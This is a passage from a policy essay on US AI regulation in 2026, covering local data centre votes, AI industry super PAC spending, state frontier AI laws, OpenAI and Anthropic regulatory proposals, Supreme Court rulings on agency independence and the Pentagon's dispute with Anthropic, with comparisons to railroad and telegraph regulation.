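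Local groups had prepared many of these votes. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. In Vineland, New Jersey, residents organised after construction had already begun (Aronoff, 2026, *The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door*). *The Small-Town Revolt Against Big Tech* (Etelson, 2026) describes how small towns have led much of the opposition. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses that Black environmental organisers had fought the same fight for years, over pollution as well as bills. The movement is broader in this respect than the coalition behind Reagan's railroad bill, which relied on southern members whose states kept many Black farmers from voting.

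The most important result for regulation may be in Georgia, where voters elect the five members of the utility commission. Democrats won two seats in special elections in 2025, when electricity bills were the main issue, and a third in November, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. They now run a body that can already set prices and order companies to comply, a kind of body that telegraph reformers never had in any state. Georgia's legislature could still bypass the commission, as the Illinois and Ohio legislatures bypassed theirs when electric companies asked them to.

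Georgia and Maine also elected governors who want to pause data centre construction. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, which may cost close to $3.3 billion. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Ruddock is more cautious, noting that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race and that voters were also worried about prices and the Trump administration's conduct.

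### What the AI companies and their backers spent

The AI industry tried to shape these elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of it came from two networks that disagree about regulation:

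- Leading the Future wants light rules and one national law that overrides the states. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company also gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

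The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had helped write the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) finds that they spent $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in June, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Leading the Future paid for the campaign against Bores, and Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on AI.

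After that the networks grew cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

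These defeats are not good evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, but by far the biggest loss was of cryptocurrency money, more than $64 million in Ohio. Companies can also influence laws without winning elections. Western Union blocked telegraph bills for decades, mainly by lobbying Congress, and few voters followed the details.

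### The state laws

California's governor signed a law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois had approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, by the end of June 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the three.

All three laws make a developer write a plan for preventing severe harm, publish it with sensitive parts removed, assess its models for dangerous abilities and take steps to reduce the risks. The plans cover disasters such as a chemical or biological attack. The laws set high thresholds for a catastrophe, around 50 to 100 deaths and a billion dollars in damage. New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

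The three states differ mainly in who checks the companies. Illinois requires an outside evaluator. Legislators in California and New York proposed the same requirement but removed it from the final versions of their bills, in New York after fierce opposition. Companies there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. An earlier California bill, vetoed in 2024, would also have required companies to be able to shut a model down, which none of the newer bills in these states requires. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed, while those close to what the companies already did became law.

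Stigler would have predicted that legislators would copy existing practice, but this does not prove capture. They may copy it because it is the only practice they can describe, and a published plan lets outsiders notice when a company breaks it. These laws pass the test of power in a small way, since S.B. 53 is in force and carries penalties, but no state can yet stop a company from releasing a model merely because the model is dangerous.

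Safety was the most common worry in the Navigator poll, so the laws match public opinion better than the November votes would suggest. But the laws do nothing about jobs, electricity bills, land or the companies' economic power. Voters can at least amend a city charter to protect their water, but they have little to vote for if they fear losing their jobs.

### The federal government

President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. In March 2026 the White House asked again for a national law that would override them.

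In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered making companies submit their most powerful models for review before release. The executive order it issued at the start of June was weaker, setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access. Five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models.

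Less than two weeks later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power. It barred everyone except American citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, under export control rules meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. So the government can already restrict a model overnight, but it has no settled standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous for Americans.

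In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Any bill that Trump vetoes will need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law. CSIS describes the Trump administration as consistently favouring deregulation, and in March the White House asked for a national law that would regulate AI only lightly.

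Committees can still investigate without the president's signature. After the election Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas, as Stanciuc reports. Senators ordered the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the electric industry, which began seven years before Congress broke up the holding companies.

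### OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's plan

OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic published its own eight days later. Both companies want Congress to require tests for the most capable models, and they focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. They differ on who should have final authority. The terms of Anthropic's plan come from Quartz's reporting.

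| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable, with the threshold left open | Those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research |
| Who tests | CAISI before release, plus outside assessors from time to time | The company, with at least one independent evaluator reviewing the results |
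| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI, and companies hire their own yearly auditors | Companies engage the evaluators |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | The government |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | Fines linked to worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks | They stay unless Congress passes something at least as strict |

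In 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS. OpenAI now says in its blueprint that CAISI should evaluate models and recommend changes but should not "approve or block deployments". Under this proposal, a company could release a model against CAISI's advice if it published the findings and its response.

The blueprint also gives CAISI a deadline for each test and lets a company release its model if CAISI misses that deadline. If five companies each had four models a year that needed a test, and CAISI had enough staff to finish only ten tests, the companies could legally release the other ten models untested. Anyone who wanted fewer tests could get them by persuading Congress to keep CAISI's budget small.

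Before 1906 the Interstate Commerce Commission was in much the same position, because railroads could ignore the findings it published. Publicity might work better on an AI company, which has competitors and worries about its reputation, than it did on a railroad with no local competitor. But a customer choosing a model to write software has little reason to care whether the model could also help someone make a weapon.

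Anthropic's plan would pass the test of power, at least on paper. Its chief executive compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, all of which must meet binding safety rules. One weakness is that a company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, which is also a problem with OpenAI's yearly auditors. Another is that a threshold based on calculations could miss a small but capable model, as the vetoed California bill would probably have missed o1-mini.

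### Are the companies designing their own regulator?

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviews OpenAI's blueprint line by line. She sets aside OpenAI's motives and asks whether the plan would work, but several of her criticisms are still relevant to regulatory capture.

Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI does not yet have methods for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself, and may need years to develop them. If Congress acts on the whole blueprint at once, the state laws will disappear before the federal system works. Similarly, after the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate interstate railroad rates, almost twenty years passed before the ICC clearly had the power to cap them.

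Khan also objects that CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it is meant to measure. Government needs some help because it lacks the models, the techniques and many of the people, but an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most. Federal law normally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and answer comments, but the blueprint does not mention this. The yearly audits would check only whether a company had followed its own plan. Khan notes that the government could assess the frontier companies itself, since there are only about five, and perhaps do so faster and more independently.

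She writes that the blueprint limits safety to catastrophes and so leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which cause most of the everyday costs of regulation for a company that sells products. She accepts that there is a case for this limit, since the worst outcomes are catastrophic. OpenAI would leave electricity and environmental policy to the states, so the states would still have to deal with the complaints that moved voters in November. Anthropic would ask Congress and the states to improve unemployment insurance, which would help people only after they had lost their jobs.

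OpenAI defends these choices by arguing that elected governments should decide the pace of AI, that frontier risks are national, and that one set of rules is better than many. It wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually because a new office with too much work for its staff would fail. It opposes giving one institution the power to block releases because useful expertise is spread across many institutions. It also says that rules limited to the biggest risks would spare small firms. Khan replies that a startup would still face the full cost of audits and tests once it grew large enough to compete with OpenAI.

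Some of these arguments are good. A badly staffed gatekeeper could do real harm by holding up useful models. But a developer that wanted strong oversight eventually could have proposed letting CAISI block releases once it had the staff, and OpenAI did not. OpenAI's president is also among the largest donors to the network that wants Washington to override the states. The override is the part of the plan that Congress could deliver most quickly and that is worth most to the company.

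Neither plan offers the companies what Insull wanted in 1898, a legal monopoly in exchange for price control. Any firm could still enter the market, and nobody would guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic a return. The industry is also divided, since one network spent millions to defeat a legislator the other was trying to elect, and Stigler's theory works best when companies want the same thing. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the companies have not captured a regulator yet, because hardly any regulator exists. The evidence to watch is which provisions Congress keeps. A law that overrode the states and left CAISI without power over releases would be the kind of harmless law Charles Adams of the Union Pacific hoped for.

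### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than either company. He has called for the public to own half of the big AI companies and, separately, for a national ban on new AI data centres. According to *The Nation*, *The Washington Post* said the ban "would make the Luddites look good", referring to the English textile workers who smashed machines.

The case for public ownership is strongest on economic power. If a few companies end up earning a large share of the national income, half their profits would go to the public, whatever a commission did about prices. Officials would also see the companies' accounts and plans from the inside.

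The price would be a problem, as it was for the telegraph. Suppose investors have put $200 billion into a company that the stock market values at $800 billion. Buying half would cost the government $100 billion based on the amount invested, or $400 billion based on the market value. The difference is profit that the company has not yet earned. Creswell and Orton argued over this gap in 1873. Congress could avoid paying by making the companies pay a tax in shares, but the courts might treat that as a seizure.

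Government ownership could also weaken safety rules. If the government owned half of OpenAI and a federal agency held back a model that was about to earn $10 billion, the Treasury would lose $5 billion. The government would therefore have a reason to protect OpenAI from regulators. It would also have a reason to protect the company from competitors, much as Britain's Post Office may have protected its telegraph from the telephone.

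### Who could play the part of the Grange

Lehrer and Covey want people debating AI to learn from the Grange. In their account, its members liked railroads and foreign trade but were angry that distant companies made decisions that could ruin a town without consulting it. They conclude that communities should have honest information and decide for themselves, and higher levels of government should step in only when the effects cross local boundaries. They think a town can decide about a data centre on its land but should never try to regulate a model.

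The description of the farmers fits the evidence, since the witnesses of 1886 wanted more railroads and factories, but on better terms. The claim that state regulation "didn't work" is too harsh, because the state commissions gave Congress a model to copy in 1887. If the comparison holds, it supports letting the state laws on frontier AI continue until Congress has something better.

The comparison with railroads is weaker when it comes to what people want. Grain farmers needed the railroad and wanted it to charge less, so they had something to bargain over year after year. The Ohio villages that changed their charters wanted no large data centre at all. Once a village has won, it has no company to regulate, and its residents have less reason to keep meeting. *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley* (Quart, 2026) describes people in Northern Virginia who joined the fight mostly to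 protect their homes and private communities. They are effective while a building is going up nearby, but they have no obvious interest in how Anthropic tests its models.

The Grange shrank within a few years, but later organisations carried on the cause, and the farmers' votes stayed concentrated in districts they could win. A replacement today would need local branches, members who pay or turn up for other reasons, and a stake in AI that lasts beyond one vote.

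Conserve Ohio has shown it can work in many towns at once, and it now knows whom to call. Finding that out was most of the cost of organising in the example of the 50 million customers. Electricity customers have a lasting interest because a bill arrives every month, and in Georgia they elect the regulator, but few belong to a customers' organisation. Labour unions have local branches, dues and a permanent interest in jobs. Workers and activists have also formed the Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against one Republican in North Carolina, who lost. Public First has far more money, but much of it comes from Anthropic, one of the companies a regulator would oversee.

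People who fear job losses and disasters from AI are scattered across the country, while opponents of data centres are concentrated in particular towns. As a result, the best-organised groups in 2026 are fighting over land and power lines. The people most worried about the models can point to polls and have the support of a few legislators and a super PAC.

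## Whether the United States can still create a lasting regulator

If one of these groups grew into something like the Grange and persuaded Congress to set up an AI commission, Congress could not simply copy the law of 1887. The Supreme Court has since changed who controls such a commission, who decides what its statute means, and how far it can interfere with what a company publishes.

### Commissioners whom the president can fire

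The 1887 act let the president remove a railroad commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without alleging any of these grounds. Humphrey soon died, his executor sued for back pay, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The justices reasoned that the FTC filled in the details of laws for Congress and helped the courts with cases, so its members held no part of the president's executive power. Congress created dozens of commissions on that understanding.

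In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who cannot answer for officials the law protects from dismissal by the president. On this reasoning, an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies or sues them.

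Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that the Constitution mentions removing officials only by impeachment, and that Congress and presidents had agreed on limits on firing commissioners since 1887. She also noted that other safeguards depend on those limits. A law may reserve two of five seats for the other party, but a president who can fire those two members can leave their seats empty. The FTC now has two commissioners, both Republicans.

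The Court left some exceptions. On the same day, it sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Neither interpretation helps an AI agency much, since it would have no predecessor like the early national banks.

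A second exception is more useful. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could probably protect the members of an AI commission from being fired if the commission only tested models and published what it found. If the commission could also block a release, the president could fire its members. The railroad commission of 1910 could give orders and its members were protected, but Congress can no longer create a commission with both.

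Congress can still make an agency harder for one party to run. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before the agency can act. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act. If the president fires the other two, the remaining three can do nothing until the Senate confirms someone new. If the law forbids releasing a model without a licence, no new model can be released in the meantime, and the AI companies will press the president to fill the seats. If the law allows a release unless the commission objects, the companies benefit from the empty seats. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the second design, because a company could release its model if the government missed a testing deadline.

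### Whether presidential control makes agencies more accountable

Roberts's practical argument is that protected commissioners answer to nobody whom voters can punish, whereas voters know whom to blame for a bad decision if the president controls the agency. He wrote that independence shielded commissioners from the president but not from politics. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, said that an agency insulated from the president tends to come under Congress's influence instead.

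The railroads' history gives this argument some support. In 1950, railroad witnesses dominated the hearings against giving a chairman chosen by the president more control of the ICC. The commission began freeing trucks and railroads from its controls only after Jimmy Carter appointed commissioners who wanted to, against the wishes of the licensed truckers. Huntington's theory also supports the argument, because a commission that only the industry watches depends on it for political support, while a president needs votes from across the country.

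But a company that wants a favour would then have only the US president to persuade, and the donations by OpenAI's president show that AI executives are willing to give money to politics. An agency's policy could also swing every four years, which would be a problem for a regulator that needs a decade to build up testing skills. Presidents already had a good deal of control before *Slaughter*, since Carter changed the ICC through appointments alone. The ruling mainly lets presidents make such changes faster and leaves nobody from the other party inside the agency to object.

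Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with Roberts, worried about the powers the president would now control. Congress had let these agencies write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, perhaps only because it thought the commissioners were safe from dismissal. Marver Bernstein had made the same observation in 1955. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress needed only a simple majority to grant the powers but would need two-thirds of both houses to take them back over a veto. A Congress that distrusts the sitting president therefore has a strong reason to give a new AI agency very little power.

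He also described how a president might use the agencies together. A business that had fallen out of favour might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, then face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices, and then a prosecution under a new rule from the securities regulator.

### The Pentagon's label

The federal government can act against an AI company without a commission, as it did against Anthropic in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. They told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and told defence contractors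 not to do any business with it, even non-military business.

That description comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which the judge called the government's written justification "slim". Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

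The Pentagon had also relied on a second law, a 2018 supply chain statute, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

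The government's position is reasonable for its own purchases, since any customer may drop a supplier and an army has cause to worry about a tool that its maker can change. But the label also bars contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic lost the business because it kept limits on its model. Other companies could conclude that caution will lose them business, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want them to learn. The government can put real pressure on companies this way, but the president and the defence secretary decide what the pressure is for, and it works only on companies that want government work or have customers who do.

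### Who decides what the law means

In the 1890s judges weakened the railroad commission by reading its statute narrowly and rehearing the facts of each case. They stopped rehearing the facts after 1906, but narrow readings have now partly returned.

From 1984 until 2024, the *Chevron* rule required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still consider the agency's view, and they still defer to the agency on facts.

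The Federal Communications Commission classed broadband companies as common carriers in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and restored the classification in 2024. Under *Chevron*, a federal court upheld the first decision and most of the reversal. But in January 2025 another federal court, relying on *Loper Bright*, ruled that the law did not allow the 2024 classification. So an existing agency could not safely declare AI model companies common carriers, and Congress would have to do it.

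Judges are stricter still when an agency claims a very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power stations, the Court named the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming "extraordinary" power to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court told the railroad commission much the same in 1897, when it said that a power to set rates "is never to be implied". An agency that tried to stop a model's release under a general duty to protect the public would probably lose.

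Congress can deal with much of this by careful drafting. *Loper Bright* rests on a 1946 statute that tells courts to decide questions of law, which Congress could amend, whereas *Slaughter* rests on the Constitution. Even under *Loper Bright*, Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and judges will then check only that the agency stayed within the bounds of that authority and gave reasons. If a law covered only models trained with more than a fixed number of calculations, the agency could not act when a small model like o1-mini turned out to be capable. A law that told the agency to set the threshold and revise it every year would hold up much better.

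That remedy has limits. Gorsuch wants the Court to strike down laws that hand agencies too much of Congress's job, though the Court rejected such a challenge in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. The Court also ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties against them. A company accused of lying about its safety tests might claim the same right, and if it succeeded, an AI agency would have to seek its largest fines in court.

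Clear drafting does not guarantee success either, since the short-haul rule was in the statute itself and judges still emptied it of meaning.

### Chatbots and common carriers

Western Union sent telegrams that its customers wrote, so nobody thought that a duty to carry them all interfered with the company's own opinions. Social media companies have a stronger claim that such a duty interferes with their expression. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how the largest platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a company choosing what to show in a feed is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not change the mix of views because it thinks the balance is wrong.

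Nobody knows yet how far this protects AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a company that lets an AI tool choose posts is still making an expressive choice of its own. In May 2025, in a mother's suit blaming a chatbot company for her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's answers as protected speech.

The answer matters more for some rules than for others. A law requiring a chatbot to treat both parties' politicians evenly would closely resemble what Florida and Texas tried. A law requiring a model company to publish its prices and charge every software firm the same would regulate the sale of a service, and courts have long allowed rules of that kind. The companies' policies on what customers may use a model for fall between the two. A company forced to serve a customer whose purpose it objects to could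 argue that the state was making it produce speech.

Courts may block even disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism, because it forced them to state opinions on disputed subjects. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold a law requiring AI companies to disclose their plans for keeping a model from helping with a biological weapon, since those plans are more technical.

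### What Congress can forbid the states to do

State commissions matter more after *Slaughter*, because that ruling concerns the president's power under the federal Constitution and does not apply to state regulators. *Loper Bright* binds federal courts interpreting federal law. A state could still create a commission with power over AI companies, and bar the governor from firing its members, if its own constitution allowed it. In Georgia, voters elect the utility commissioners directly.

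Congress could close off that possibility. It can override state law on anything it has the power to regulate, including AI models sold across the country. The effect depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, a company in New York must still report within 72 hours. If it is a ceiling, the company has 15 days everywhere, including New York.

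In 2018, in a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars Congress from ordering state legislatures not to pass a law. To override state laws, Congress has to regulate private parties instead, for example by giving AI companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress could probably ban state AI laws this way, so the ruling is mainly a risk for a carelessly drafted ban.

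The president alone has much less power over state law. An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law, but a judge must still find a reason to strike it down. The obvious argument is that only Congress can regulate trade between the states, which is the argument that defeated Illinois in 1886. The Supreme Court has since become more tolerant of state rules that affect other states. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably set conditions for models sold there, wherever a company trains them.

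### Reforms that acquire defenders

Legal power to create a regulator does not explain why some reforms last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them and found that passage alone did little to ensure they would last. A reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, by breaking up the groups that would fight to undo it and by giving other people something to lose if it ended.

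The tax reform of 1986 cut rates and closed loopholes but left the lobbyists and congressional committees in place, and Congress soon began adding new tax breaks. In 1996 Congress tried to phase out farm subsidies, but prices fell, the farm groups were still well organised, and Congress restored the payments. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had protected the old airlines, new companies entered, and the surviving airlines rebuilt their routes around large hub airports. Within a few years most of the industry had invested in the new system.

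The break-up of the electric holding companies fits this account well, because reassembling them would have been expensive whatever later regulators thought. The early ICC also fits, since Huntington traced its decline to losing the support of the merchants and farmers who had wanted it.

By this test, the state laws on frontier AI have few defenders. They require the companies to write plans, and hardly anyone outside the companies would lose money or work if the plans stopped. Illinois is a partial exception because its law requires outside evaluators, who will have staff and income to defend. But the companies pay the evaluators, who may therefore want the requirement to continue without wanting the tests to be hard. A rule requiring equal access to models would create a more independent group of defenders, because every software firm that builds on another company's model would have a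 reason to complain if Congress repealed it. Those firms have money and are easy to find, though a model company can buy the most vocal ones, as OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf.

Groups with a stake in a law also defend it after it has changed. Licensed truckers and the Teamsters, for example, fought to keep the ICC's controls on trucking, which most farmers and shippers had never wanted. Patashnik's theory is good at predicting which agencies survive, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they keep the purpose the public had in mind.
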